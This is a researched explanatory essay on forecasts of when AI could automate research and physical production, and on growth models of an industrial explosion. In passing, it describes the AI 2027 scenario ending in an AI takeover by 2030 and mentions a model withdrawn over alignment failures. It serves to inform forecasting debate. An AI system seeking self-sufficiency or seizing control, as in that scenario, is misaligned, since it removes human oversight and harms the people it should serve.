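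Some tasks also keep a person on site. Lee mentions loggers, miners, and technicians who climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but if the last 1% comes up at a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people, directed by AI through cameras and earpieces, could do the tasks that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. He accepted that an AI with people willing to do physical work for it could run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra guesses that the current AI population also depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track the number.

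Collier pressed Cotra on the many suppliers further up the chain, where the incentive to automate any one process is weak. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from one broad course of training. This analogy will hold only if robots can get comparably broad training in physical work.

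Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but points out that engineers can build an airliner but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch, and that a new kind of technology might take decades. Neither offers much evidence, and Cotra says it is hard to show that this route is very unlikely. Someone who dismisses it should therefore expect self-sufficiency somewhat later than Cotra does.

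Cotra and Lee would both revise their forecasts if robots developed differently than they expect. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids, and how much of chip and power production still needs people. If automation doesn't spread through that supply chain in the next few years, she will conclude that progress is slower than she expected. Lee would watch humanoids in particular. He expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would confirm his view.

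### AI 2027 and the road to a robot economy

Forecasts of fast automation had a public following before this debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters tracked in the *AI Prophecy Index* (2025), argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts in 2025 and continues to superintelligence.

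The scenario begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to win users, while more specialized agents begin to change coding and research. During 2027, AI fully automates coding, then outperforms human researchers, and then becomes superintelligent. Each step speeds up the next through recursive self-improvement. The scenario turns to physical production only after that. Superintelligent systems design robots, companies convert car factories to build them, and governments open special zones where companies can build without the usual permits. According to 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, the scenario reaches an AI takeover by 2030.

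Besides clever designs, the robot economy needs investors to keep paying for data centres, and it needs grid connections, memory chips and chip-making equipment to arrive on time. Some factory work that seems basic, such as folding sheet metal, is also very hard for machine learning. Kokotajlo's side can reply that an AI able to do all AI research could probably solve robotics problems too. Whether the physical build-up could be this fast still depends on the growth calculations behind an industrial explosion.

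People have often misread the scenario's dates as its authors' best guess. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, an author says that by publication it was faster than their medians, but close to the single year most of them thought most likely, either 2027 or 2028.

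A reader in that thread raised a subtler problem. The authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and a story built from likely steps tends to finish too early. Suppose a path has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. Choosing the likelier duration for each step gives a total of 18 months, but there is only a 22% chance that all three steps go that quickly. The median total is three years.

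### How the AI Futures medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, now publishes regular forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In Cotra's terms, this is parity for coding.

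By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added two methods to one based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. One of the new methods uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

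Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Nobody knows the present uplift, one of the formula's inputs. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The forecast date moves to spring 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04 and the other inputs are unchanged. It moves to late 2027 with Kokotajlo's own uplift and the 3.6-month doubling time that the Anthropic surveys suggest.

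Each author then combined the three methods with personal judgment to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

On 5 November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. Human researchers still directed the work.

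Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of reaching that level by that month had been below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

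A company has a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when it would rather have only its AI than the world's best human researchers without any AI. That is slightly more demanding than Cotra's research parity, yet the team expects it around three years before the date implied by the spacing of her milestones. Cotra wrote her post before the METR report and may no longer stand by that spacing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, she says Anthropic already seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

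Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. Most of these methods depend on information from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement supports the conclusion less than it appears to. The team wrote quickly and warned of possible errors, but thinks they are very unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

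Outsiders can't fully check the underlying evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

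Zvi takes the report seriously but does not accept the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the same acceleration. If one report can move a team's medians by three years, the team has probably not settled on the right answer yet.

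### What each milestone dates

The 2026 forecasts concern four different milestones.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, August | Median November 2027 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, August | Median January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures team, November | Likely in 2027 |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | AI Futures team, November | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
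| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years |

Lee could accept everything the AI Futures team says about research and still keep his median of 50 years. He has said it wouldn't surprise him if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. He disagrees with the team about robots, repairs and remote mines, and faster research is only indirect evidence about those. So the November forecasts imply an earlier date for full automation of production only to the extent that better AI shortens the physical work that follows.

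### Forecasts at full speed and the pauses of 2026

The AI Futures dates also depend on how fast developers choose to go. The August medians assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November medians assume that they don't deliberately slow down by much. Developers have already gone slower than they could have. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended parts of their training for a time in 2026, and that OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures.

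A lasting slowdown would delay the milestones far more than a short pause. If the superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive in September 2027, a complete two-week stop would delay it by only two weeks, but progress at half speed from November 2026 would delay it to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a similar adjustment in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculating that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move its 2027 takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

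An unconditional forecast also has to include the chance of a future slowdown. If there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out the automation of all white-collar work before 2028, the team's estimate of 35% to 65% falls to between 26% and 49%.

No one knows how likely such a slowdown is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Clark reports that about 1,337 people, including senior AI company staff, asked the United States government to help them pace progress. The calls and pauses had not produced a general halt by late November. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

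The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published "AI 2040: Plan A", subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". In November the team referred readers to it for the international agreement that would ideally follow an industry-wide pause. Plan A is a recommendation, so the 2040 in its title isn't a median forecast and doesn't contradict the team's expectation of a superhuman researcher in 2027.

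If governments adopted such a plan, the 2027 forecasts would be hard to grade because their condition would no longer hold. Cotra expects automated research to lead to automated production, so a long pause in research would delay both, and self-sufficient AI with them. A two-year pause would change Lee's forecast much less, because he allots most of his 50 years to building durable robots, and that work could continue.

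## Calculations of how fast an automated economy could grow

A few researchers have tried to calculate how fast production could grow once capable robots exist. They start from the fact that factories can make more machines but not more workers. If a country doubled its factories but not its workforce, many of the factories would stand idle. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He thinks this limit explains why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and why most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

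But factories can make robots and computer chips. Once these can do all the work, owners can reinvest most of their output in more factories and robots. Each round of investment makes the next one larger, so output compounds. This requires no inventions beyond the ones that replaced the workers, and the growth rate depends on how long a set of machines takes to produce a second set.

### The stages of an industrial explosion

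*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A warehouse worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that AI can watch each movement and suggest a better one. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The factories together must be able to make every part they need, but no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things from very small pieces. Growth would speed up again because small things are quicker to build.

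Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI itself, because data on physical work is expensive to collect and robots take time to build. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots.

They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Better-directed workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to ten.

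The factor of three for firms looks too high, because it is based on the gap between top firms and average ones, and AI can't close all of that gap. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile is only about 50% more productive than the average. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to factors AI could supply, such as good management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. On those figures, the average plant would gain about 17%, and the tenfold increase would shrink to less than fivefold. Even that increase requires more materials and equipment, since a bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks.

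### Two estimates of how fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot factories' doubling time in two ways. The first uses the value of what American manufacturers produce. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, and these produced nothing in the meantime, the capital would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. If the new factories started work at once, capital would grow continuously at 48% a year and double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years.

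The note prints these figures in billions, but they must be in trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses tables from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts, to value all private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion. A manufacturing share of $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that. The note also inverts the formula for the doubling time, but neither mistake changes the result.

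This calculation leaves out some costs, though. Part of the $2.6 trillion has to replace machines that wear out. If 8% of them wore out each year, the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 years. Robots also cost money to run, although Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from working day and night to outweigh this. They assume that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be about a year or less. Without that assumption, their figures support a doubling time closer to two years.

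Their other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume that AI direction would make each hour twice as productive, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They consider this too fast, mainly because new factories have to be built. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the cost of the new factories has to be recovered within that year, and the factory's share of the price goes up tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar don't say how large the share is. If it is 30% of the price, the robot pays for itself in about 15 months. Even if it were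 the whole price, this would take only about two years. After accounting for the higher cost of faster construction and the engineers' and managers' salaries that AI would save, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the other.

Binder's calculation gives even faster growth. In his example, a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But employers pay $30 an hour because workers are scarce. A hundred million robots would push that wage down, and each new robot would take longer to earn back its cost. The payback time is therefore better evidence of how eagerly investors would buy the first robots than of how fast the number of robots could keep doubling.

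Past growth has been slower. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

### How learning curves would speed up growth

In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same investment buys twice as many, and their number grows twice as fast. Costs have halved after one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, electronics and energy, and after about three in the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a famous exception, at only 0.2 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

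Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and that after every three doublings the cost of a robot halves, which also halves the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five years and three months, there are 512 times as many robots as at the start. If the pattern continued, the number would become infinite at six years, so something has to interrupt it. The most likely cause is some other part of the system, such as power plants, whose cost falls more slowly than that of robots.

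No one knows how fast the doublings could eventually become, and researchers mostly reason from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest doubling time for robots might be days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, and says even this may be conservative. These organisms prove that matter can copy itself quickly, but none of them can make steel or computer chips, as a machine economy would have to.

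### Binder's calculation from input-output tables

The manufacturing estimate leaves out the capital of the factories' suppliers, such as mines, power companies and builders. Binder includes this capital by using input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

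*The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the mathematics. Suppose every industry grows at the same rate *g* and people consume nothing. The output of each good then has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

For all industries together, this becomes *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*, where *x* is the list of outputs and the matrices *A*, *D* and *K* contain the materials, replacements and equipment that each industry needs per unit of output. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to produce a positive amount. This is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain, and economists call it the von Neumann rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) expresses the same idea as a growth factor, the largest number ρ for which the output of every good is at least ρ times the amount used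 as input.

A simple example is an economy with two industries and 100 identical machines, which can either build machines or generate electricity. In a factory, a machine builds one new machine a year and uses two units of electricity. In a power station, it generates two units a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Growth is fastest with 50 machines in factories and 50 in power stations. The factories build 50 machines with the 100 units of electricity, 10 machines wear out, and the economy ends the year with 140. It can grow by 40% every year, doubling in about two years. If building machines required no electricity, all 100 machines could build others and growth would be 90%.

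Binder solves the same problem for the American economy and gets a doubling time of about one year. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mines and oil wells need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
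| New equipment takes a month to enter use and new buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume roughly half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's essay gives a more favourable doubling time of 20 months for the last case, an economy that reinvests half its output. That is about twice his doubling time before construction delays, so he apparently left the delays out. Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because it can double in the year it takes to build a factory. Still, even if new buildings took two years on average to start producing, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about a year and a half.

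The result isn't peculiar to the United States. For 18 rich countries, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 in Germany, apart from Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. It also calls other researchers' earlier estimates similar, though they are only roughly so. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that in 2001 the economist Robin Hanson estimated growth of about 40% a year, a doubling time of two years. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gets 18% a year, a doubling time of 4.2 years, from a model that treats all capital as one quantity. This probably explains part of the difference, because capital includes houses and shops, which don't help to build machines and which nobody builds more of on Binder's fastest path.

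### The slower first years

An economy can't grow at its von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 80 machines in power stations and 20 in factories, because households use most of the electricity. In the first year the factories build 20 machines and 10 wear out, so the economy grows by 10%. If all the new machines go into factories, growth rises to 25% in the second year and 37% in the third, and then reaches 40%, but by the third year households have no electricity left.

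The United States has a similar problem. Machinery is about 1% of its output but would be 17% on the fastest path. In the second part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines a planner who shifts the economy toward that path without letting anyone's consumption fall. He measures the economy's size by energy output, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. Energy output doubles after 4.3 years at today's operating hours, or after 2.4 years if plants run day and night. With construction delays and some growth in consumption, he thinks four to five years is most plausible for the first doubling, even with round-the-clock work. The second takes a little over two years.

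Economists have proved in turnpike theorems that such a planner does best to join the fastest-growing path early and stay on it most of the time. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes the best path as identical to the fastest-growing one apart from an initial adjustment. Without a planner to coordinate them, real investors would bid against one another for machine tools and construction crews, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

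Starting with little investment would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into the robot industry each year. If they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the robot industry reinvests everything it makes.

These figures are also relevant to the dispute between Cotra and Lee. In the second part of the series, with plants running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Lee thinks an economy without people would need 100 million to a billion robots. If Binder is right, building them would take about a decade once a good design and a capable AI existed, so most of Lee's 50 years would have to be spent developing the design.

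### What the calculations assume

Binder assumes AGI at the outset, so his work doesn't predict when this growth would start. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series. A person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, and Binder nearly agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

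He also assumes that AGI would soon lead to capable robots. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that the hardware has been adequate for decades. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. These examples show how much a clever operator can do with a crude hand, but they are weaker evidence that a cheap machine could work at a person's pace for years without constant repairs, which Lee doubts.

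In Binder's technical work, the economy's doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing. The economy would still grow very fast, but this is a large change, contrary to his essay's claim that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. The same calculation roughly covers a robot that costs $30,000 but does a tenth of the work, though not one that can't do some of the work at all.

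The cost of computing is even harder to estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that one server can replace about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the human brain's processing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In the comments on the first part of the series, Binder conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expected them to fall quickly. Another commenter suspected that factories for the most advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he hadn't looked into it in detail and said the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a general weakness of the method, because an industry's average purchases reveal little about a single machine that only one company can make.

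Using 2017 production methods biases the estimate in the other direction. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive, so they bought costly machines to save on workers. With cheap robots, they could use more labour and spend less on machines. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but needed less capital per ton, and the von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since then. An automated economy could also do without offices and build equipment that costs less but wears out sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines these changes in its third part and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder calls the changes a grab bag and is most confident that offices could be eliminated.

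Growth this fast also depends on someone wanting it. On the fastest path, the economy produces mostly machinery, metals and buildings for its own expansion, which few people want for their own sake. Binder argues that competition would provide a motive. If two equal countries could both grow at his maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. This might persuade a government that fears its rivals. But governments restrict construction for many reasons, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists regulation among the things that could keep growth from increasing tenfold. Binder thinks rules would slow the build-out without stopping it, since the work could move to another country. He says much the same about slow adoption and tasks that only people can do.

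### Energy and raw materials

Metals are unlikely to be the main limit on growth. Miners dig the best ore first, so a larger economy has to process more rock for each ton of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that at ten times today's output, copper mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton, and iron mines 1.4 times as much. This barely affects the growth rate because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment. Some rarer metals would become much more expensive, and manufacturers would have to find substitutes or use less.

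Oil is a more serious problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building an economy five times as large would take more than is left. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, so Binder also calculates growth for an economy that runs on electricity. With plants running day and night and the costs he projects for 2030, it would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power or 1.5 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 1.9 years. None of these figures allows for construction delays or consumption, and Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage was far too little. If people also consumed half of output, an economy that ran on solar power would probably take more than three years to double.

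With today's technology, the energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast a solar-powered economy could grow. A factory that runs on solar panels can't copy itself until it has generated the energy to make the next set. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the energy payback time of solar power at 1.6 years, including the energy that goes into everything the power industry buys. Because growth compounds, the economy could still double in 13 months, or in about 17 months once its other needs are included, but not in days or weeks.

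The usual reply is that today's solar panels are far from the physical limit. Duckweed also runs on sunlight, and within two days it captures as much energy as it took to grow. Binder argues that manufacturers could get much closer to this speed. Most of a panel's mass protects it outdoors for 25 years, but a panel that lasts one year is good enough in an economy that doubles every few months. With help from Anthropic's Claude, he designed a minimal system of thin panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories and the time needed to build them, the system could double in 16 days.

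The design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on supply chains with almost no waiting. It would also exhaust today's reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five to six times current world energy use. Seawater contains more iodine, though, and other cells might not need caesium. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains. The objection therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on growth, but it does apply to the first years of an industrial explosion, when factories would still be using panels much like today's.

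The Earth's ability to shed heat would eventually stop the expansion. Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview, estimates that people could use energy equal to roughly 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet before waste heat made it too hot to live on. Energy use would have to double nine or ten times from today's level to reach that limit. An economy that doubled every year would get there in about a decade, and would then have to become more efficient, move into space or stop growing.

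## Growth models and the tasks that stay human

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double about once a year holds only if machines do all the work. Many economists expect people to keep some of it, so they forecast much slower growth. They estimate how much slower using task-based models, in which output depends on many tasks. Producing a loaf of bread, for example, requires growing the wheat, milling it, baking the dough and driving the loaf to a shop. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

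The models also need a rule for how tasks combine. For 100 equally important tasks, the usual one is the constant-elasticity formula:

*Y* = *A* × [(*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ + … + *x*₁₀₀^ρ) ÷ 100]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of productivity, and *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀ are the amounts of work, human or mechanical, that go into each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and ρ (rho) is σ rewritten for use in the formula. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the scarcest one limits output. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on the plentiful tasks raises output somewhat, but only up to a finite limit. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited.

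### When 95 tasks in 100 become free

Suppose each of the 100 tasks gets one unit of labour, and machines then become able to do 95 of them in unlimited quantities at no cost. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so each task adds 1 ÷ *x* to the sum. The 95 automated tasks now add nothing. If their former workers can do nothing else, the other five tasks still get one unit of labour each and add 5 to the sum. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05, and raising that to the power −1 gives 20, so output rises 20-fold. If the displaced workers move to the five remaining tasks, each task gets 20 units of labour. The sum falls to 0.25, and output rises 400-fold.

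In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the general formulas. If a share *f* of tasks stays human, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)) when labour can move and (1/*f*)^(σ/(1−σ)) when it can't. With *f* at 5%, the gains are:

| σ | Labour moves to the remaining tasks | Labour can't move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20-fold | None |
| 0.3 | 72-fold | 3.6-fold |
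| 0.5 | 400-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.7 | about 22,000-fold | about 1,100-fold |

The largest gains are unrealistic because every machine costs something to run. If machines and people together did only ten times as much of every task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold.

Binder argues that an industrial explosion could happen even if a few tasks could not be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That is the top row of the table, so Binder is cautious about substitution. He is less cautious about the workers, because the 20-fold figure requires all of them to do their new tasks as well as the people already doing them. If only a quarter could, the labour in those tasks would rise from 5 units to about 29 and output could grow less than sixfold, while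 if none could, output wouldn't grow at all.

How serious this is depends on which tasks are left. Most people could learn to carry boxes where a voice in an earpiece tells them to, but few could quickly replace the specialists who adjust chip-making machines. People might have time to learn the specialists' work, though, because on Binder's figures 20-fold growth would take roughly a decade, including the slow first years. He expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then, but this isn't certain, because the tasks that machines learn last are presumably the hardest. The 20-fold figure also depends on the human tasks taking up a twentieth of all working time. If they took up a quarter, output could only quadruple.

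### Baumol's cost disease

A task can also hold back growth because people want a person to do it. Such services become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol, who explained it. A nursery, for example, has to pay its staff enough to stop them leaving for better-paid jobs in industry, even though each looks after no more children than before.

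In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers either make toys or look after children, and families want one toy with every hour of care. At first, an hour of work produces either one toy or one hour of care. Then output per toymaker doubles every decade.

| Year | Toymakers | Carers | Output of each | Growth over the decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 10 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
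| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 30 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |

Toymaking improves as fast as ever, but growth dwindles because so few people still make toys. An hour of care costs one toy at the start and eight toys after 30 years. Output can't exceed 100 until someone finds a way to look after children with less labour.

Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but denies that this would stop physical production from expanding. He is right about services that people consume. A robot factory doesn't need more babysitters to build another robot factory, so a shortage of babysitters could hold down GDP while steel output kept doubling. But if the factory can't run without human technicians, a shortage of technicians would limit physical output too.

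Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human labour for 5% to 10% of current tasks. With σ at 0.7, this would allow output to grow 1,000-fold or more. Even if the share were 25% and σ were one-third, output could grow eightfold, which they consider enough for explosive growth if it happens in less than a decade. For growth to average 30% a year, the eightfold increase would have to happen within eight years. The 5% to 10% is a guess, but the result would hold even if the guess were fairly far off.

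### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most detailed case that human tasks will slow growth. They call these tasks weak links because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one, and they set σ at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti draw part of their evidence from what firms spend on computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite a review that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, though some recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

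Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because, when wages rise, firms can hand whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This is a good reason to go below the published figures, but not a reason to choose 0.3 in particular. The choice matters because, with 5% of tasks left to humans and labour unable to move, the gain is 3.6-fold at 0.3 and about 1,100-fold at 0.7.

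Jones and Tonetti then estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. Machines' share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If it had stayed at a third, 87% of the growth in productivity would have been lost. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti got the shares by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

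Their forecast comes from a model in which AI automates research as well as production, so automation produces ideas that speed up further automation. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must always stay human. In reality, something outside the model would interrupt growth before then.

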